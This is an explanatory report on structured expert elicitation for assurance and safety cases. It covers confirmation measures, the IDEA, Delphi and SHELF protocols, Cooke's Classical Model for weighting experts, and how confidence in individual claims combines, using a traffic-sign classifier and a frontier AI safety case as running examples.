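A third measure, which Good developed from wartime codebreaking with Turing, compares the claim with its opposite. It is the logarithm of P(*E*|*C*) / P(*E*|¬*C*), where ¬*C* means that the claim is false. If an expert thinks that a classifier within the limit would pass this test 90% of the time and one outside it 15% of the time, the ratio is 6. An outside classifier could pass that often if, for example, the test images lacked dense fog. Starting from a prior of 0.6, the probability of a pass is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.6, and Bayes' rule gives

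P(*C*|*E*) = 0.6 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.9

The analyst can use this to check whether an expert's answers are consistent. If the expert gave the same prior and pass rates but put P(*C*|*E*) at 0.99, at least one of the numbers does not reflect what the expert believes, and the facilitator can ask which.

The measures can rank the same evidence differently:

| P(*C*) | P(*C*\|*E*) | Eells | Keynes | Good |
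|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | log 1.5 | log 6 |
| 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.02 | log 1.02 | log 1.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 | log 1.1 | log 11 |

By the Eells and Keynes measures, evidence that raises an expert's probability for a claim from 0.6 to 0.9 is stronger than evidence that raises it from 0.9 to 0.99. By Good's measure, the second is stronger because it cuts the expert's doubt to a tenth of what it was. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the measures to agree in most assurance work, where people look for strong support. But this disagreement is in the range of probabilities that matters most for safety, so an analyst should record both P(*C*) and P(*C*|*E*) rather than a single score.

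The same reasoning helps a panel decide which evidence to request next, because evidence adds most when the experts would not expect to see it if the claim were false. Suppose their confidence in the claim is 0.9 after the first test, and the car maker offers a second test on similar images. They expect a pass with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.85 if it is false, so a pass would raise their confidence only to about 0.91. For a test in real dense fog, they might instead expect a pass with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, and a pass would raise their confidence to about 0.98.

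Experts must also be asked about the claim that matters. Everyone can be nearly certain that the classifier read 2,995 test signs correctly, but Bloomfield and Rushby advise measuring how strongly the evidence supports the further claim about its performance on the road.

They do not explain how to obtain the probabilities from experts, or how large a change is enough. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, point out both gaps and try to fill the first by obtaining probabilities from a panel of language models. A protocol such as IDEA could be used to obtain them from human experts instead.

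### From first answers to second answers

Before the first round, the experts attend an introductory meeting in person or by phone. The facilitator explains the procedure and why the decision needs their judgement, and goes through the questions if there is time. To train the experts, the organisers can set practice questions whose answers will soon be known, such as tomorrow's weather or next week's share prices.

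The experts then work separately. Under the guide's rules, they may consult any source and talk to anyone except the other panel members. An assurance panel may need a stricter rule, because the test records are often confidential. Each expert submits numbers and the reasons for them.

The analyst looks for slips, such as a highest estimate below the lowest or a percentage in place of a count, and checks with the expert before correcting any. The experts receive a graph of all the answers under code names, with the group average and the written comments. The facilitator starts the discussion with the answers that differ most and asks what could make the true figure higher or lower. If one expert puts the probability of the sign claim at 0.5 and the others put it near 0.9, the facilitator would ask what could cause a failure that the others have not considered. The low answer may come from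 a misreading of the question or from knowledge that nobody else had, for instance that the camera's lens heater fails in freezing fog.

In an example from the guide, a group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a reef. The first answers averaged 10.16, although only one expert's answer was above 0.50. After the discussion, that expert and two others changed their answers, and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14. This is only one question, and using the median would have limited the effect of the extreme answer without any discussion. But the median would not have shown whether the expert had made a mistake or knew something important.

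After the discussion the experts answer again, privately and without having to agree. The analyst leaves out anyone who dropped out after the first round, combines the remaining experts' answers, and sends the result to the group for a final check. The record should include every expert's second answer as well as the combined one, since an average of 0.8 could come from five people at 0.8 or from four at 0.95 and one at 0.2. In the defence study, a second facilitator wrote down the reasons that experts gave in the discussion. These notes are also useful for an assurance case, because a specific reason for a low probability is a defeater that the developer can respond to.

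The closest published use of IDEA to the review of an assurance case may be the repliCATS project, in which experts judge claims from scientific papers one at a time. *Evaluating meta-analysis as a replication success measure* describes how each expert reads the background, gives a probability that a repeat of the study would produce the same finding, explains the reasons for it, discusses the differences with the other experts and then gives a second probability. According to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, by researchers who helped to develop IDEA, the protocol has helped experts predict accurately which findings replicate. Those predictions can be checked against a repeat study, but a car maker may never measure the true error rate of its classifier.

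### How Delphi and SHELF differ

Delphi is an older procedure in which experts answer privately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. In SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, experts also start by answering privately, but the group then agrees on a single probability distribution. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) compares these and other procedures for use in healthcare.

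| | IDEA | Delphi | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between experts | One discussion with a facilitator | None beyond the summaries | Discussion with a facilitator, usually face to face |
| Private answers | Two rounds | Several rounds | One round before the group meets |
| Consensus | Not required | Traditionally the aim | Required |

Delphi has no agreed definition of consensus. For questions answered with a single number, researchers have required anywhere from 51% to 80% agreement. The European Food Safety Authority's version avoids the problem by fixing the number of rounds and averaging the final answers. In one application, similar to IDEA but without the conversation, three melanoma specialists gave their probabilities, saw each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and then answered again.

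In SHELF, an experienced facilitator first questions each expert and then leads the group towards agreement. If the experts still differ, the facilitator asks them how a rational, impartial observer would sum up their views. Suppose three experts put the probability of the sign claim at 0.9 and one at 0.5. With equal weights, IDEA would average these to 0.8 and keep all four answers on record. A SHELF group might settle on 0.85 if the observer would find the dissenter's reason weak, or on 0.6 if that reason revealed a fault the others had missed.

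Soares and colleagues suggest that SHELF may suit subjects with little evidence, where experts can build on each other's knowledge. They also warn that the push for agreement can make the final distribution too narrow. For a robustness claim, one expert's doubt about fog may be the most useful result, which favours a procedure that preserves it. Soares and colleagues did not test which protocol gives the most accurate answers, so the choice rests largely on these considerations.

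### Anchoring, the developer's framing and dominant voices

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees or thinks of. If the first page of the evidence pack gives an accuracy of 99.9%, experts may start from that figure and adjust too little. To counter this, experts using IDEA give their lowest and highest estimates before their best one, and they see background figures and other people's answers only after the first round.

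The evidence for both is thin. Hemming and colleagues cite earlier work on judgement to support them but test neither. The finding that the four-step format reduces overconfidence is about the width of experts' intervals. Experts could still give suitably wide intervals around a best estimate that is too close to the developer's number. Organisers who want to know whether a headline figure influences experts could show it to half the panel and compare the two halves' first answers, although with ten experts they would detect only a large effect.

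Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to read ambiguous evidence as support. A developer writes an assurance case to show that a system is acceptable, so reviewers may see the favourable evidence first. Barrett and colleagues propose giving other people the explicit job of finding flaws. The team first criticises its own case, for example by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. Specialists from elsewhere in the company then look for defeaters, followed by outside reviewers. The developer revises the case after each stage.

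In an elicitation, the question about P(*E*|¬*C*) has a similar purpose. To answer it, experts must imagine a classifier that breaks the limit and ask how it could still have passed the test. An expert who has just thought that the test might lack fog images may be less impressed by a perfect score.

The support for outside challengers comes from practitioners' reports. In one, an external review of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch, which a participant attributed partly to the reviewers' lack of a strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. This is a single case with no comparison group. Barrett and colleagues also argue that the biases of developers and challengers largely cancel out, like those of opposing lawyers in court. However, the two sides may not be equally strong, particularly if the developer pays the challengers and controls what they can see.

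In a discussion, a senior or forceful expert may sway the others by status alone. IDEA counters this with private answers, code names and a facilitator, and by not requiring agreement. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used IDEA to identify emerging issues and kept scores anonymous in both rounds to prevent peer pressure from distorting them. On a small assurance panel, code names may not hide who wrote each comment, because if only one member knows cameras, the others can guess who commented on the lens.

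Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) provide more direct evidence in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups and asked them to forecast 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the number of stranded turtles. The feedback and discussion helped remove ambiguities, and both individual and group answers improved in the second round. The defence study also found gains in the second round.

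These results support having experts answer, discuss and answer again. They do not show that anonymity caused the improvement, because the researchers compared earlier and later answers from the same people, who might have improved partly because they had more time to think. To isolate the effect of a dominant panel member, researchers would have to compare panels that answer privately with panels that answer aloud.

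### Are robustness claims too vague or too new for numbers?

Many people who work on safety cases doubt that confidence in them should be quantified. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantified confidence negatively, one viewed it positively, and five had no opinion or were unclear. Some doubted that a single number could capture qualitative evidence or that the results would be trustworthy. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that link probabilities, and had found that experts could supply useful figures for them.

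Part of the objection is about vague claims, and better wording can often answer it. Experts who cannot agree on what would make "robust in bad weather" false are not ready to accept the claim, even in words.

Rating confidence as low, medium or high leaves readers to guess what number "high" means, just as "adequate" does, though a verbal scale may seem more honest when evidence is hard to quantify. Bloomfield and Rushby allow such ratings. They recommend mostly qualitative judgements, with numerical trials to help people see how prior beliefs and counterclaims affect the result. In the reef study, Hemming and colleagues report that critics in environmental management have found verbal categories vague and open to inconsistent use. Official assessments of the Great Barrier Reef mostly use a scale from "very good" to "very poor", but feedback suggests that many of the experts would prefer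 a more detailed method that includes uncertainty. A panel that wants to use words can define each one as a range, for instance "high" as 0.95 to 0.99, and ask for a number when the exact value affects the decision.

People may also be bad at probabilities. In a well-known experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most think it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which can't be true. Another standard problem describes a disease that affects 1% of people, and a test that detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having the disease, but the average answer is around 85%.

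Bloomfield and Rushby reply that people may be judging how strongly the evidence supports each statement, and that they do this fairly well. Linda's description does support the idea that she is a feminist, and a positive test does make the disease more likely. But if experts asked for P(*C*|*E*) instead report how impressive the evidence is, they could give a high number after a strong test report even if the claim was very unlikely to begin with. The analyst can guard against this by asking separately for the prior and for the chance of the same result if the claim were true and if it were false, and then applying Bayes' rule.

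The concern that a topic is too new for expert judgement is harder to answer. Soares and colleagues give the example of infection rates for a new virus, where experts may have seen too little to form an opinion they can express in numbers. If they could barely narrow the range of plausible values, the exercise may not be worth doing. The same may be true of a claim that a new defence will withstand attacks nobody has invented yet.

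Even then, experts assessing a new defence can often start from what happened to earlier ones. Croce and Hein, for example, retested more than 50 models and found nearly all of them less robust than reported. That record justifies a low prior, though how low depends on how closely the new defence resembles the old ones. If the panel's plausible probabilities still run from 0.1 to 0.9 after the discussion, the car maker has learned that the evidence does not settle the claim. It can then run another test or narrow the claim to attacks that testers have already tried.

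## How are the experts' answers scored and combined?

After the second round, the analyst has a set of answers from each expert and needs a single answer for the assurance case. The analyst can weight every expert equally, or first score the experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well.

### Equal weights

With equal weights, each of *n* experts counts for 1/*n* of the result. For a yes-or-no claim, the analyst averages the experts' probabilities. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) note in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* that this method spares the analyst from having to defend an uncertain choice of weights.

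When experts estimate a quantity, such as the number of misread signs, the analyst should average their probability distributions rather than the end points of their intervals. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the end points gives an interval from 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions puts about half the probability near each expert's interval, so the disagreement remains visible.

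This example comes from *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), which also gives a real case. Forty-eight experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distribution was close to 200.

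### Cooke's Classical Model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the Classical Model, the best-known method of weighting experts by performance. For each question, an expert states a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, which are the values that the expert believes the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below. Answers from the IDEA protocol fit this format once the analyst has converted them to 90% intervals. The expert in the earlier example, with a best estimate of 80 misread signs and a converted interval of 29 to 209, would have percentiles of 29, 80 and 209. The organisers must tell experts beforehand that they will treat the best estimate as the 50th percentile.

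The experts answer the calibration questions in the same way as the real ones. The three percentiles divide the possible values into four bins, and the true answers should fall into them with probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The analyst counts how many of the *N* true answers fell into each bin and compares the observed shares, *s*, with the expected ones, *p*. The measure of the difference is the relative information

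*I*(*s*, *p*) = *s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)

where an empty bin contributes zero. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least 2*N* × *I*(*s*, *p*). In other words, it is roughly the chance that an expert whose probabilities were exactly right would do at least this badly through bad luck. A high score is good.

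An expert could be well calibrated but useless, for instance by giving enormous intervals. The information score therefore rewards concentrated distributions. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest range that contains all the experts' percentiles and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. If *r*₁ to *r*₄ are the shares of this range that the expert's four bins occupy, the score for the question is

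*p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*r*₁) + *p*₂ ln(*p*₂/*r*₂) + *p*₃ ln(*p*₃/*r*₃) + *p*₄ ln(*p*₄/*r*₄)

and the expert's information score is the average over the questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst scales the weights to add up to 1 and uses them to average the experts' distributions. In a common variant called item weights, the analyst uses each expert's information score for the individual question instead of their average across questions, so an expert who gives a wide interval on an unfamiliar topic has less weight on that question.

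The cut-off is needed so that, in the long run, experts get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, recalls that the theory does not determine its value. The usual solution, suggested by the statistician Simon French, is to try different values and keep the one that gives the combined distribution the best score when it is scored as if it were another expert. Some practitioners set the cut-off low enough for every expert to keep some weight. Cooke considers this inconsistent with the theory but says that it has worked well.

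### Two experts and ten calibration questions

Suppose two experts on the sign panel answer ten calibration questions, and the true answers fall into their bins as follows.

| Bin | Expected count | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 5th to 50th percentile | 4.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 50th to 95th percentile | 4.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |

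Expert A's 90% intervals contain only four of the ten true answers. The relative information is

2 × 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) ≈ 0.751

Multiplying the relative information by 2*N* = 20 gives a statistic of 15.0, and the calibration score is about 0.002. Expert B's intervals contain nine of the ten answers. Expert B's relative information is 0.075, which gives a statistic of 1.5 and a calibration score of about 0.68.

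One of the ten questions asks how many of 100,000 signs an earlier version of the network misread in an unpublished re-test. Expert A's percentiles are 60, 70 and 80, Expert B's are 40, 90 and 160, and the true number is 240. The smallest range covering all of these is 40 to 240, which becomes 20 to 260 after the extension. Expert A's bins occupy 40, 10, 10 and 180 of its 240 units, so A's information score for this question is

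0.05 ln(0.05/0.167) + 2 × 0.45 ln(0.45/0.042) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.75) ≈ 1.95

Expert B scores 0.41. Both experts missed the true answer, but the information score rewards narrow intervals whether or not they contain it.

If these are also their averages over the ten questions, the products are 0.0035 for Expert A and 0.28 for Expert B. Expert A therefore gets about 1% of the weight, despite an information score nearly five times as high. The weights depend mostly on calibration, because calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands between experts, while information scores rarely differ by more than a factor of ten.

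The choice of weights can change the conclusion about a claim. If Expert A gives the sign claim a probability of 0.96 and Expert B gives it 0.56, equal weights produce 0.76 and performance weights produce about 0.56. Any cut-off between the two experts' calibration scores would exclude Expert A's probability, but the analyst should still keep Expert A's reasons on record.

The calibration score penalises intervals that are too wide as well as those that are too narrow. This may surprise safety engineers, who usually worry more about overly narrow ones. An expert whose 90% intervals contained all ten answers, five in each middle bin, would score 0.55. An expert with one answer below its interval, one above, and four in each middle bin would score 0.83.

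### Scoring yes-or-no claims

The Classical Model is used for percentiles of quantities, but a panel may also give probabilities for claims that prove true or false. Analysts usually score these probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). An expert who gives a claim a probability of 0.9 scores 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and an expert who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. The analyst averages the scores over many claims.

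Experts get the best expected Brier score by stating their true beliefs, but the penalty for slight overconfidence is small, including in the range where high-confidence safety claims fall. Suppose that 95% of a certain kind of claim prove true. An expert who gives each claim a probability of 0.95 can expect an average score of 0.0475, and one who gives each 0.99 can expect 0.0491. The second expert states only a fifth of the appropriate doubt, but a panel would need a great many claims to detect the difference.

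Cooke objects to scoring each question separately and adding up the scores. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, repeat his example of an expert who gives heads a probability of 0.5 on every toss of an unfamiliar coin. That expert gets the same total after 50 heads and 50 tails as after 100 heads, although the second result shows that the probability was badly wrong. The objection is correct for a single expert, but the Brier score can still rank experts, because one who had given heads 0.9 would have scored far better on the 100 heads. To check calibration, the analyst has to group claims with similar stated probabilities.

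### The Australian defence study

In 2017, the Australian Department of Defence used the Classical Model together with IDEA to estimate losses of an aircraft, code-named Skua, that its forces had never flown. A foreign air force had data on its own losses, so Hemming and colleagues asked experts how Australian losses would differ because of factors such as weather or inexperienced crews. The experts answered 17 questions of interest and 15 calibration questions, most of them about past events.

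The researchers emailed the questions as a spreadsheet and gave the experts two and a half weeks to answer. The experts then discussed the results and revised their answers at one of two two-day workshops. Of 113 people invited, 20 completed both rounds. The researchers excluded 11 of these experts from the scoring, who had seen or already knew at least one calibration answer. One calibration question duplicated another. The results are therefore based on 9 experts and 14 questions.

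The average expert was severely overconfident, with 90% intervals that contained the true value only 36% of the time. Poor calibration is common. Cooke and colleagues report that about three quarters of 530 experts in 49 studies had calibration scores below 0.05. In the defence study, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise appeared to predict who did well.

Combining the nine experts helped a great deal. The table gives the first-round results, before any discussion.

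| | Individual experts | Equal weights | Performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% intervals containing the truth | 36% on average | 93% | 93% |
| Calibration score | Below 0.05 for eight of nine | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Information score | 1.21 or more | 0.77 | 0.84 to 1.07 |
| Calibration × information | 0.10 or less | 0.41 | 0.55 to 0.71 |

The improvement in calibration came with wider intervals. A typical expert's interval covered 31% of the range of the group's answers, while the equally weighted interval covered 63%. Performance weighting narrowed the combined interval somewhat without leaving more true values outside it.

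After the discussion, eight of the nine experts were better calibrated, and their intervals typically contained two or three more of the 14 true answers. Six still scored below 0.05. The combined score for equal weights rose from 0.41 to 0.49. The scores for performance weights fell, and two of the four versions did worse than equal weights in the second round, but item weights remained ahead.

An organisation that now relies on one reviewer gets most of the benefit from asking several people and averaging their answers. The evidence for performance weights is weaker, because Hemming and colleagues scored the combinations on the same 14 questions they had used to set the weights.

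### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Early comparisons had the same flaw. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies that Cooke and Goossens analysed. The paper also notes that the comparison reused the calibration questions and measured success by the product of calibration and information, both of which had been used to set the weights.

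A fairer test would use the questions of interest, but their true answers are seldom available. Researchers instead use cross-validation, calculating the weights from some of the calibration questions and testing them on the rest. Colson and Cooke review the first attempts, which left out one question at a time. Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, too few to rule out chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, then no significant difference across 40.

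Cooke replied that leaving out one question is biased against performance weights. In his example, one expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. Each expert's weight depends on how well they predicted the tosses. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts get equal weight, so their combined probability of heads is 0.5. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert appears to have done better and gets four times the second expert's weight. The combined probability of tails falls to 0.32, and the analyst then tests it on the missing tail. The bias is real, but the example doesn't show how large it is in actual studies.

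In each of 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, Colson and Cooke set the experts' weights using 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the other 20%, averaging the results over every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least this one-sided would be about 0.001. When Cooke and colleagues extended the analysis to 49 studies, performance weights did better in 42.

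On the held-back questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. Performance weights still had the higher combined score because their distributions were much narrower, which more than made up for their slightly worse calibration. That trade-off may suit a forecaster but not a regulator who mainly fears an unexpectedly high failure rate.

Performance weights also did better on a separate measure of accuracy. Eggstaff and colleagues analysed about 75 million test predictions and found that the middle estimate from performance weights was closer to the truth than the one from equal weights 74% of the time. The predictions reused a limited number of studies in different splits, so they are far from independent.

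Performance weights can do badly in a particular panel even if they succeed on average. In the worst of the 33 studies, they scored less than half as well as equal weights on the held-back questions. The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights with each possible group of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on the questions. Cooke and colleagues concede that cross-validation supports the method in general rather than any specific set of weights.

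Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts were due to chance. For each study, they shuffled the answers to each question among the panel members 1,000 times. If the experts were equally skilled, the real and shuffled panels should have similar calibration scores. In 20 of the 49 studies, however, the real panel's average score was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels' averages, while chance would produce two or three such studies. Some experts therefore do better than others across a whole set of questions. Since each expert usually answered everything in one sitting, the test cannot show how much of the difference would remain a year later. Cooke and colleagues also estimate that the experts may have been interchangeable in about a fifth of the studies.

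Researchers still dispute whether weighting experts unequally brings any benefit. Bolger and Rowe (2015) questioned the benefit in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*. A reply with the same title, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), objected that their evaluation had not used the large body of public data on expert performance. Bolger and Rowe (2015) answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* that only experiments could settle the matter. Morgan (2015), in *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple*, shared some of their reservations about using calibration questions to set weights.

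The public data are good evidence that performance weights do better than equal weights on average. But the data come from studies in other fields and measure success on calibration questions. An assurance panel could reasonably calculate the result with both performance weights and equal weights. If the sign claim has a probability of 0.76 with one set of weights and 0.56 with the other, the safety manager needs to know that the probability depends on how much each expert is trusted.

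### What could calibration questions for robustness look like?

No published set of calibration questions for machine learning robustness appears to exist. For the Classical Model in general, Hemming and colleagues pass on advice from Cooke and others to use at least ten questions, choose ones that resemble the real questions, prefer predictions to past events, and avoid established facts that experts could remember. The defence study adds that calibration questions should have the same format as the real ones. Its first ten calibration questions asked for ratios while the real questions asked for numbers of aircraft, and this confused some experts.

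Good questions may be easier to find than they seem. Cooke and colleagues observe that suitable measurements often exist but are unpublished. Developers and test laboratories may have re-test results that no panel member has seen. The questions below are invented examples.

| Possible calibration question | Skill it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A developer reported that a defended classifier withstood attacks on 62% of images. What figure did a second team find in an unpublished re-test? | Judging how thorough an attack test was | Experts can do well by always guessing below the reported figure |
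| How many of 100,000 signs did version 3 of the network misread in an unpublished road test? | Predicting road performance from test results | Version 4.2 may fail for different reasons |
| A network misread 30 of 1,000 signs in artificial fog. How many did it misread in real fog of the same density? | Judging whether simulated conditions are realistic | Few developers have matching real images |
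| How many wrong labels did a second team find in 5,000 test images? | Judging the quality of test data | The second team may also make mistakes |
| What percentage of signs will the test cars pass in dense fog next month? | Estimating the operational profile | The answer arrives late, and the month may be unusual |

It is not known whether such questions would predict skill on a real robustness claim. In an early experiment by Cooke and colleagues, teachers at a technical training institution scored significantly better than their students on technical questions, in both calibration and information, but about the same on general knowledge. Questions therefore need to come from the experts' own field. In the cross-validation studies, performance on some questions from a field helps to predict performance on others from the same set.

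A robustness claim may differ substantially from its calibration questions. Re-tests of old defences involve known attacks, while the claim may depend on attacks that nobody has invented yet. An expert may also score well without reading the test reports by subtracting 20 percentage points from every reported figure, because earlier re-tests often found lower robustness. That rule of thumb reflects real knowledge, but it doesn't help to tell a sound report from a poor one. The organisers can make it less effective by including re-tests that confirmed the original figure.

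A single weight would also misrepresent an expert whose skill varies by subject, such as a camera engineer who is excellent on fog but poor on attacks. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) describes a trial that used language models as the experts and set Cooke's weights separately for each subject. Simple averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, and Cooke's weights had a clearer advantage when some were unreliable. Weighting a human panel this way would take 50 calibration questions for five subjects at ten each, more than three times as many as in the defence study.

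Questions can also overlap too much. If all ten concern re-tests of the same network, one unexpected flaw, such as a faulty camera setting, could push many of the true answers above everyone's estimates. The usual calibration score counts each of these as a separate error. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated perfectly calibrated experts answering related questions. Such experts should score below 0.05 about 5% of the time, but they did so in up to 68% of cases with 100 strongly related questions, and in up to 14% with ten.

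Calleo's simplest correction replaces *N* in the formula with the number of independent questions that would carry the same information. If the ten questions in the worked example were equivalent to only five independent ones, Expert A's calibration score would rise from 0.002 to 0.06 and A's weight from 1% to 24%. Adding questions about the same network helps only up to a point. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25 in Calleo's model, even an unlimited number of them carries no more information than about 15 independent ones. Using re-tests of different networks by different teams is better.

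### Leaked answers

The defence study left 11 of its 20 experts out of the scoring because they had already seen answers to the calibration questions. The organisers had put links to the sources of the answers in the questionnaire and told experts not to open them, but some misread the instructions and opened them as background reading. Others had not opened the links but had seen the answers quoted elsewhere.

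Even a small leak can distort the weights. Suppose Expert A from the worked example learns two of the answers that had fallen outside A's intervals, one below and one above, and moves the intervals to include them. The counts change from 3, 2, 2, 3 to 2, 3, 3, 2, and the calibration score rises from 0.002 to 0.10. If the information scores stay the same, Expert A's weight rises from 1% to about 41%, though A's judgement is no better.

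Experts already knowing the answers is a particular risk in machine learning, because researchers publish many results openly and specialists are likely to have read them. A developer's employees may also have seen unpublished results. The organisers can ask the questions in a supervised interview, as many users of the Classical Model do, and have each expert say afterwards which answers they already knew. Questions about future events avoid the problem, but their answers may never become available. In the defence study, the rainfall figure for one weather station was not available in time, so the researchers used the average of nearby stations.

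For the sign classifier, the organisers could collect the experts' predictions before running the re-tests, so that nobody could know the results in advance. But the car maker would have to pay for the tests, and the analyst could not calculate any weights until they were finished.

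## How do judgements on single claims combine into confidence in the whole case?

Once a panel has given probabilities for the claims at the bottom of an assurance case, someone has to decide how far to trust the claim at the top. An analyst can calculate confidence in the top claim from the judgements about the claims and evidence below it, a method called propagation. The experts could instead judge the top claim directly, but then nobody could see how much each piece of evidence contributed to their answer.

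### Multiplying probabilities and adding doubts

The traffic-sign case has four sub-claims. A reader must also accept that the four together are enough to establish the top claim. In Assurance 2.0, a condition of this kind is a side-claim. Suppose the panel gives these invented probabilities:

| Claim | Probability | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier misreads at most 1 in 1,000 of the verification images | 0.95 | 0.05 |
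| The verification images are sufficient | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| The testers worked independently of the developers | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| The test platform represents the one in the car | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Side-claim: these four are enough | 0.95 | 0.05 |

If the top claim needs all five, the simplest rule is to multiply their probabilities:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

The product is correct if the claims are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true would not change the probability of any other.

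The second rule adds the doubts, because the chance that at least one claim is false can't exceed the sum of each claim's chance of being false. Here the doubts add up to 0.25, so the probability that all five claims are true is at least 0.75, however the claims depend on each other. It is exactly 0.75 only if no two claims can be false together. Barrett and colleagues give independence as the condition for equality, but independent claims can be false together, which is why the product of their probabilities is slightly higher than 0.75.

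The two rules give similar results when the doubts are small. Bloomfield and Rushby compared them in 2022 for a step with five sub-claims and a side-claim. When each claim has a probability of 0.99, both rules give 0.94. When each has a probability of 0.90, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.53, while subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gives 0.40.

### From seven components to 131

Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to a fragment of a safety case for a frontier AI system, one of the most capable general-purpose models. The fragment supports the claim that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the system offline. This claim depends on three others: that monitoring detects every new attack within one day, that staff update the safety case within five more days, and that they take the system offline within another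 day. The fragment also has four side-claims, for seven components in total.

For illustration, the researchers assigned the three claims probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 based on the evidence for each, and added some doubt about the side-claims. Multiplying all the probabilities, including those for the side-claims, gave a confidence of 0.2 in the whole case. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gave a negative number, which they rounded up to 0.

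Barrett and colleagues then asked how confident an assessor would have to be in each of the seven components to reach 95% confidence in the fragment. If the components are equally probable, the answer is about 99.3% under both the product rule (0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.9927) and the sum of doubts (1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 0.9929). They expect this to be extremely difficult to achieve because the claims involve complex organisations and poorly understood systems.

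A complete case has many more components. If it had 131, each with a probability of 99.3%, and all were independent, the probability that all of them hold would be 0.993^131, or about 40%. Without independence, adding up the doubts shows only that this probability is at least 8%. To reach 95% overall with independent components, each would need a probability of about 99.96%, a doubt of about 1 in 2,550. A panel would need thousands of calibration questions to show that its doubts were accurate at that level.

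This arithmetic assumes that the top claim can be true only if every component is. If a developer had seen some of the test images, the third sub-claim in the sign case would be false, but the classifier might still meet its limit on the road. The 40% is therefore the probability that nothing in the argument is wrong, and the top claim may be more probable than that.

The product rule also lowers the result for more thorough cases. If the car maker adds a relevant sub-claim with a probability of 0.99, the result falls, although the case now covers more of what could go wrong. A developer could raise the result by leaving sub-claims out. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2022 method let analysts adjust the result by hand to correct for this, but Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are ad hoc and hard to reproduce.

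### Shared causes and alternative support

Claims in an assurance case are rarely independent. In the cyberattack example, the same team and budget may handle monitoring, updating the safety case and shutting the system down. In the sign case, one careless labelling team could spoil several tests at once.

The effect of a shared cause depends on how the sub-claims support the claim above them. The table shows the result for two sub-claims with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90.

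| Support for the claim above | If the two are independent | Lowest and highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | 0.855 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Either is enough | 0.995 | 0.95 to 1 |

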